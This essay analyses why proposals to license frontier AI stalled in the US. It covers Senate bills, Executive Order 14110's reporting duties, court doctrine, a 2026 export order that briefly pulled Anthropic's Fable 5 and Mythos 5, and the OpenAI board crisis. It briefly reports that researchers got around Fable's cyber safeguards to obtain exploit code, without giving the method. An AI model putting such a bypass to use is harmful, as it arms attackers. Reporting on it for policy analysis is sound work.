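Thune and Klobuchar argued that self-certification would create fewer government bottlenecks than licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it applies much less to Romney's bill, because reviews were optional and had a 90-day limit. His framework also covered very few developers, if any, since its sponsors said the models it was meant for did not exist yet. The bill authorized $50 million for the new office, a small expense for the government and less than 0.2 percent of what Schumer's group wanted to spend on AI innovation each year. Developers would have had to pay for testing and security, but a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford those too.

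Some resistance may have come from committees protecting their jurisdiction. Schumer's group acknowledged that AI did not fit neatly within any single committee, and it said from the outset that it wanted to complement the committees' work. A new agency would have raised the question of which committee should oversee it. This motive is hard to document, but in 2026 Ted Cruz, by then the Commerce Committee's chair, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Jurisdiction cannot fully explain the resistance, because Romney put his proposed office inside the Commerce Department, which would have left it under the Commerce Committee, and he still found no sponsor beyond his small group.

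Other members of Congress thought existing agencies could handle AI. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force led by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, issued a report recommending that existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors and that Congress proceed in small steps. The report did not propose a licensing agency. Schumer's group also wanted existing law to apply to AI and asked the committees to look for gaps.

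Supporters of an agency replied that frontier models were one of those gaps. A banking regulator can act if a bank uses Heron to make discriminatory loans, but it cannot stop the developer from selling Heron to someone who wants to make a virus. Romney's framework made the same point, that frontier models pose risks that do not fit neatly within any agency's jurisdiction. His bill cited a September 2023 Senate hearing at which witnesses warned that the government might lack the authority to respond to such risks. This is a good reply to the task force for the most dangerous models, but it supports new powers more than a new agency, because Congress could give those powers to an existing department, as Romney's bill proposed.

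Several senators distrusted regulators more generally. Hawley had warned in May 2023 that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them. Thune wanted to "limit government intervention," and his cosponsor Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, praised the bill's "light-touch framework." The clause that denied the Secretary of Commerce a veto is probably the clearest evidence of how this distrust affected the bill. The committee would let the government write binding standards and collect reports, but not keep a system off the market because of a report's contents. The text of the bills supports this explanation for the failure of licensing more than any other.

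An agency would also have needed technical staff that the government did not have. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman and Marcus had used expertise as an argument for an agency. In Pillsbury's summary, they argued that an agency staffed by experts could adapt to changes in AI much faster than Congress could pass new laws. Romney's bill was meant to make hiring easier. It would have let the office recruit up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on hiring and pay, brought in staff from other departments, and required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Whether skilled engineers would have left AI companies for those jobs is uncertain. Existing institutions were poorly placed to help, since Schumer's group had to ask for money to clear years of overdue maintenance at NIST's buildings. The staff shortage is therefore a strong argument against requiring licenses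 immediately, but a weaker one against starting to build an agency.

The outcome of the 2024 election probably mattered more than the legislative time lost to the campaign. Republicans won the Senate and chose Thune, the lead sponsor of the Thune–Klobuchar self-certification bill, as majority leader, so he took control of the floor from Schumer. The campaign did leave less time for legislation, and The Washington Times reported in April 2024 that Congress was putting other bills ahead of AI. But Young had already lowered expectations in January, before the campaign was fully under way, and the Commerce Committee approved Thune's bill during the campaign.

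### Whether licensing bills did worse than other AI bills

Most bills fail, so the fate of these few says little without a comparison. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin attempted to measure the failure rate for AI bills in *From Proposals to Enactment*, which they presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They collected 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 and sorted them by where they ended up:

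| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Reached a calendar but went no further | 13 |
| Passed | 3 |
| Declined | 1 |

None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. The researchers say that 4.23 percent of AI bills reached a final outcome, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills, but by their own counts the AI figure is four out of 150, or 2.7 percent. Their categories also add up to 146 bills, leaving four unaccounted for.

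The dataset has no category for licensing, so it cannot show directly whether licensing bills did worse than other AI bills. As a rough baseline, if any AI bill has a 2 percent chance of passing (3 out of 150), the chance that both the Graham–Warren bill and Romney's bill would fail is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 percent. Almost any two AI bills would be expected to fail too. The Thune–Klobuchar bill got further than most by reaching the calendar, but one bill is not enough to show that milder bills generally do.

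The researchers also used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a bill affects its odds of stalling. Bills about advanced AI, the category closest to licensing, were not significantly more or less likely to stall than others (p = 0.33). Only the number of sponsors had a p-value below 0.05, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). This finding is fragile because the model tested twelve features. The researchers say they used a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold is about 0.004, so the result is significant only if 0.027 had already been adjusted. The bills from 2023 and 2024 also do not fit the pattern, since Thune and Klobuchar's bill had eight sponsors and left committee, while Graham and Warren's had two and did not.

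The sample is also probably far from complete. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of legislation that concerned or mentioned AI in the Congress of 2019 and 2020 alone, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports 181 AI-related bills for 2023. Many of these may mention AI only in passing. Even so, a follow-up paper, *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, describes its dataset as all AI-related bills from 2017 to 2025.

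*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a larger study by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, examined 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. Agreement between the parties mattered most later, when a bill was close to becoming law. If Congress works in a similar way, bipartisan sponsorship would have helped the Graham–Warren and Romney bills only after a committee had sent them to the floor, and no committee did.

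## How far a president can license AI without Congress

On October 30, 2023, while senators were still working on bills, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework about seven weeks earlier. The order required frontier developers to report to the government but did not require anyone to get a license. Because Biden imposed the reporting duty without a new statute, it was the first test of how far a president could act without Congress.

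### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term means, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten public safety or security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

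Developers had to describe their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held a model's weights and how they protected the weights from theft. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior. The order specifically required results on biological weapons and on whether a model could copy itself, two dangers that Altman had raised in the Senate. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' locations and computing power.

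Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for these reports. For a related rule on cloud companies, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. He directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. Microsoft had proposed similar customer checks in its blueprint.

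In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it knew of, and in September it proposed making the reporting requirement permanent. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) cites a clause of the Defense Production Act that lets the president obtain whatever information "may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the act. The clause expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing powerful models, whether the armed forces could rely on them, and how an adversary might misuse them.

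If Heron's developer planned to start training in September, it would have to notify Commerce by April 15, because each quarterly notice would cover plans for the next six months. Commerce would reply with detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer them. Once it had no more large training runs to report, it would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

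Reporting would have taken companies little time. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Commerce had not made the rule final by then.

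Even the reporting duty drew criticism. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, noted that worries about social harms such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had driven the order, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War defense law. If a president can survey AI companies because the armed forces might use their products, he or she can survey almost any industry for the same reason. But that law defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and space, and Commerce gave a military reason for each kind of information it wanted.

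A more specific objection is that Commerce was using a survey power to run a regulatory program. Its industry surveys usually ask about matters such as employment, finances and supply chains. This one would have required a few companies to report on the safety of their products for as long as they kept building large models. The reports would also have described how each company guarded its model weights, information that could help someone steal them. Commerce acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and noted that the act requires it to keep such submissions confidential.

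### Why a power to ask is not a power to forbid

Suppose the red-team tests show that Heron can help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the proposed rule, the developer would have to report that result and describe what it had done in response. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, which the developer would have to answer within seven days, but Commerce could not order the developer to stop training Heron or keep it off the market. The developer could release Heron without breaking the rule, as long as it reported the result.

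Other parts of the Defense Production Act do let the president give orders. He can make a company put defense contracts ahead of its other work, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. A creative lawyer might argue that the president could keep Heron from the public by allocating it entirely to defense work. But the act bars him from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

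Whether a model counts as a "material" is debatable, and a company can copy software without using it up, though the computers that run it may be scarce. The larger difficulty is that these powers exist to get the government more of something it needs, whereas a licensing agency would refuse to license Heron because the model was too dangerous to sell.

If Congress had created a blocking power, the reports would still have made it easier to use, because the government would have learned about Heron before training began.

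### A licensing order in court

If a president nonetheless cited the Defense Production Act and ordered Commerce to license every model above 10^26 operations, Heron's developer would probably sue, and its lawyers would start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and found it in neither. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but the government admitted that Truman had not met its conditions and complained that the procedure was too slow. A president who used the act to license AI while ignoring its limits would be in a similar position.

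Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action and weakest when the action went against the will of Congress. If Congress had been silent, the president's power might depend on the urgency of events. Heron's developer would argue that Congress had considered licensing and declined to enact it. The government could fairly reply that the licensing bills died without a vote, whereas Congress had debated and rejected a seizure power in 1947, five years before Truman acted. The failed bills therefore look more like silence than refusal. The president would still need some power of his own, such as his role as commander in chief. That role is a much stronger basis for licensing a model that can disable the electrical grid than for licensing every large model.

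The developer would next cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity production from coal toward gas and renewable energy. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a vague phrase, before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. This rule is known as the major questions doctrine. Licensing an industry that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars in investment would almost certainly count as a major question, and the Defense Production Act contains no licensing scheme for AI.

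The government's best reply is that Congress deliberately writes national security laws broadly so presidents can respond to dangers it did not foresee. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to defend in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA, the emergency law behind Biden's cloud rule, did not let the president impose tariffs. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so how far it applies in national security cases is still unsettled.

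Courts would also defer less to the government's reading of the statute than they once did. For forty years, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court added that Congress can still give an agency discretion, and it mentioned "appropriate" as the kind of word that does so. The information clause in the Defense Production Act uses that word, so *Loper Bright* was probably not a serious threat to Biden's reports. However, discretion over what information to collect does not help an agency that wants to forbid something.

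A clear licensing law from Congress would end all these arguments, but it could still be challenged under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until the government approves. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program. He sued, and a district judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants too few procedural protections.

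The Bernstein litigation is weaker authority than its reputation suggests. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, the government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a binding precedent. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation of anything, so they are less like a mathematician's publication than like machine-readable code, which the panel did not rule on. Other appeals courts have accepted that code can be speech but have given the government more room to regulate what the code does.

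No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech, or whether requiring a license to sell access to a model would be a prior restraint. If judges saw a First Amendment problem, a law with precise standards, short deadlines and a quick appeal would be much more likely to survive than one that let officials refuse any model they disliked.

### Licenses to export model weights

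The president has a stronger position on exports, because Congress has already authorized licenses for them. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a license before it sends sensitive technology abroad.

In January 2025, just before Biden left office, the bureau applied this power to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. It also limited exports of AI chips. Heron's developer would have needed a license to send a copy of the model to customers in many countries. It could still have released Heron in the United States without a license, and foreigners could have used it over the internet while the weights stayed in an American data center.

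In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation," as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rescission removed the category of controlled technology that would have covered model weights. The Trump administration therefore had no rule about models to apply when it decided to restrict one a year later.

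### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

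Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would now need an "individually-validated license" to export either model anywhere or to give it to any foreign person "wherever located," including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

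The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a claim by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

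Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, so Anthropic's account can't be checked against it. According to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so the government had also had a chance to find the flaw earlier.

### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public notice or comment. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

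The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports for military intelligence. Harvard Law Review found the second an odd choice, because it concerns users from specific countries, including China and Russia, while the letter restricted people from every foreign country. Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence use he feared.

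The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. For foreigners inside the United States, the government would have to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. According to the Harvard Law Review, a chatbot's answer probably doesn't count as a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

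Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. This is a real concern, and Anthropic has warned about it. But a skilled engineer can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code from the program itself, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. If the possibility of copying does not make access to a program an export of its design, it is hard to see why it should do so for a model.

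Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber weapon might itself qualify. This theory supports restricting dangerous answers much better than it supports banning all foreign use, including requests for recipes or homework help. He also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

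Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Such suits are difficult because the act exempts the bureau's decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so challengers generally have to show that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside their powers. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have decided whether access to a model is an export.

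### How the suspension ended

Commerce first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company described as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers," while Fable 5 stayed offline, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

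In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious flaws quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

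The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered some of these commitments anyway. But it made them while its most powerful products were off the market, so it had little choice about the review that Trump had decided on June 2 to make voluntary.

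### Whether the order was a license

Legally, the order was a license requirement, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as being in a Commerce Department "licensing regime." In practice, the order worked more like a power to block a model after its release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 without asking anyone, and the model came down only after the government learned of a problem and acted. Commerce then ended the dispute by removing the requirement, first for certain users and then for all.

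The order also did not create a system that other developers could follow. It named two models from one company, and Heron's developer would have needed a license only if it received its own letter. It could not have prepared for one, because Lutnick's letter, unlike drug law, set no safety standard. When he lifted the controls, he said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

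The order's effect within the United States also depended partly on Anthropic's inability to tell American citizens apart from foreigners. Export law gave Commerce no clear power over citizens who used Fable at home, but they lost access too. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, so the same letter might have much less effect on a company that had prepared for it.

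Other companies still had reason to take the episode seriously. Mayer Brown reports that another developer, at the government's request, first released its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step" toward a wider release. Such a request is harder to refuse when a competitor's best product has recently been unavailable for 18 days.

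Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the blunt response to a lack of better tools, because the country has no standard process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds one. That is a good argument for giving the government a more limited power, bound by rules. Amodei himself had argued a few days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing finds unacceptably dangerous, as long as the law guards against political favoritism.

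### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

Concern about favoritism came from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on the military's terms, but it did not follow through. Instead, Gulf Times reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk on March 3, a label the government usually reserves for contractors tied to foreign adversaries.

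The threat and the designation are hard to reconcile. The government first threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude because the military needed it, then treated the company as too risky to supply the military at all. Anthropic sued, calling the campaign unlawful retaliation. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reported in June that a federal appeals court had refused in April to pause the designation, although another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude. The refusal did not settle whether the designation was lawful, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June.

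Neither measure could have worked as a license. The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide a model, and the designation meant that Anthropic lost military business but could still sell Claude to everyone else. The measures gave the government bargaining power, which depends on how much a company needs federal contracts. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept releasing new models, including the two that Commerce later forced offline.

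## The OpenAI board crisis and the backlash against AI safety groups

Eighteen days after Biden signed his order, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the best-known supporter of licensing. He returned to his job within five days. Some investors and commentators concluded that people who feared an AI catastrophe could not be trusted with power. If members of Congress drew the same conclusion, the crisis may help explain why licensing lost support in Washington.

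### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI. On November 17, four of them removed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown policy center. OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

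Brockman quit in response. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for two days and tried to bring Altman back. The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

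The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which the firm based on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority but hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed his removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

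OpenAI paid for the review and did not publish the full report, so the summary alone would be weak evidence. But people with no reason to protect Altman have since given a similar account of the motive. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped fund in its early years. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the firing. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed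 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Murati, who had worked for Altman's return, testified that Altman told different people opposite things. Altman blamed misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board.

### Why people blamed effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement to do as much good as possible, guided by evidence and calculation. Many of its supporters consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and McCauley had served on the board of a charity that housed several of its organizations. The movement's reputation was already poor. Two weeks before the firing, a jury had convicted one of its most famous former donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

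It was therefore easy to believe that two effective altruists had nearly destroyed a valuable company because they feared its products. In an essay for the technology news site The Information, the early OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

The claim that Toner and McCauley removed Altman over AI safety is not well supported. Removing him from the six-member board took four votes, so they also needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, and Sutskever wrote the memo criticizing Altman. Shear, who had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, wrote during the crisis that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale later reached the same conclusion.

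Beliefs about AI risk may have made the directors less tolerant of Altman's conduct, which is a much more modest claim than that they fired him to slow AI down. The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, and directors who worried about catastrophe had more reason than most to insist on honest information. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival that several former OpenAI employees had founded with a stronger emphasis on safety. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were supportive. Toner publicly disputed this, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

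### The campaign against AI safety groups

The backlash against AI safety groups had begun at least a month before the firing. On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the foundation's money. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the article for Fortune, noted that the foundation also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

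The critics worried that the fellows would direct Congress toward speculative disasters and away from problems such as biased algorithms, while helping the companies closest to their funder. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies the harms of existing AI systems, applied this argument to licensing. She said in the article, as quoted by the right-wing magazine The New American, that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it.

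Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation had no say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate organization, ran the fellowship. This is a better defense against the charge of direct control than against the charge of influence. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, and a funder can shape a program by deciding which subjects it covers. But most policy fellowships have a funder with policy views, and the reporting did not show that any fellow had written a licensing provision at the foundation's request.

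Three days after the Politico article, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who spoke at one of Schumer's forums that month, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto." He argued that AI could save so many lives that slowing it down would be "a form of murder," and he described "existential risk" as one of the names used for a campaign against technology. His list of "patron saints" included the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wanted technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible.

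In an essay that June, Andreessen had compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Prohibition. The Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while the bootleggers expected to profit from the ban. He cast safety advocates as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who, in his view, wanted the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. The comparison explains how a sincere campaign could end up serving an incumbent, but it doesn't show that safety advocates are wrong about AI.

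Raji and Andreessen made similar arguments against licensing, though they agreed on little else. Raji wanted regulators to address the harms AI was already causing, while Andreessen wanted very little regulation of any kind. A senator of either party could therefore find a respectable reason to distrust licensing before the dispute on OpenAI's board became public.

### Whether the crisis changed Congress

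The order of events gives little support to the idea that the crisis killed licensing. Biden had already settled for reports from developers in October. Thune and Klobuchar introduced their self-certification bill on November 15, two days before the firing, so senators had been drafting a milder alternative for some time. Young's statement in January that the Senate would pursue limited bills fits the idea better. But in April, five months after the crisis, Romney and three colleagues made a bipartisan proposal to license frontier models, which would be odd if the crisis had made licensing politically impossible.

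The AI roadmap that Schumer's group of four senators released in May 2024 did not recommend a licensing agency. This casts some doubt on critics' view that Open Philanthropy's network was running AI policy. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, staff members funded by the foundation worked for all three senators whom Schumer had chosen to investigate AI with him. No Senate offices were better placed to promote a licensing agency. The staff members may have had less influence than the critics feared, or they may not have been pushing for licensing at all.

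Commentators have inferred, without direct evidence, that the crisis turned Congress against licensing. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) described how Washington had gone from worrying about AI to promoting it, and quoted the journalist Karen Hao on what Altman's firing revealed about power in Silicon Valley. But he attributed the change mainly to the Trump administration's hostility to regulation and to Altman's reversal. He quoted no legislator who gave the crisis as a reason for opposing a license, though this omission proves little, since he was not trying to explain individual votes.

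Public opinion can't easily explain the change either. The Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, and 51 percent were a year later.

The crisis may have mattered more inside OpenAI. Three of the directors who had been willing to overrule Altman lost their seats, and employees and investors showed that they could defeat the board. People with a commercial interest in avoiding licensing now had firmer control of the company, which had asked for licensing in 2023. But Altman himself had made that request, so the change of directors cannot fully explain why he later abandoned it.

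One could also draw the opposite lesson from the crisis. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves and that governments needed to regulate them. OpenAI's board had the formal power to fire its chief executive, but its decision to do so lasted less than a week. This is a fairly good argument for giving some power over AI to a body whose members do not depend on the company.

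### The charge against Anthropic

The suspicion of safety groups outlasted the Biden administration. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

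Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's transparency law, partly because it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, but it does not rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and a law that makes its rivals publish safety plans could help that reputation. Critics had first used the regulatory capture argument against licensing, and Sacks was now using it against a much weaker kind of law.

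### Super PACs on both sides

By then, the two camps were preparing to fight over seats in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs started in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation that would replace state AI laws. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Brockman, whom OpenAI's board had removed as chairman in 2023, gave the network $25 million with his wife, and another $100 million was linked to Andreessen's venture capital firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

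Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, set up a rival group that supports stricter rules. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, works alongside several super PACs. Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* pointed out that news outlets had widely assumed the first gift would pay for campaign advertising, and that neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit had corrected them. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

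The Los Angeles Times noted that Public First received millions from donors whose names were not public. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

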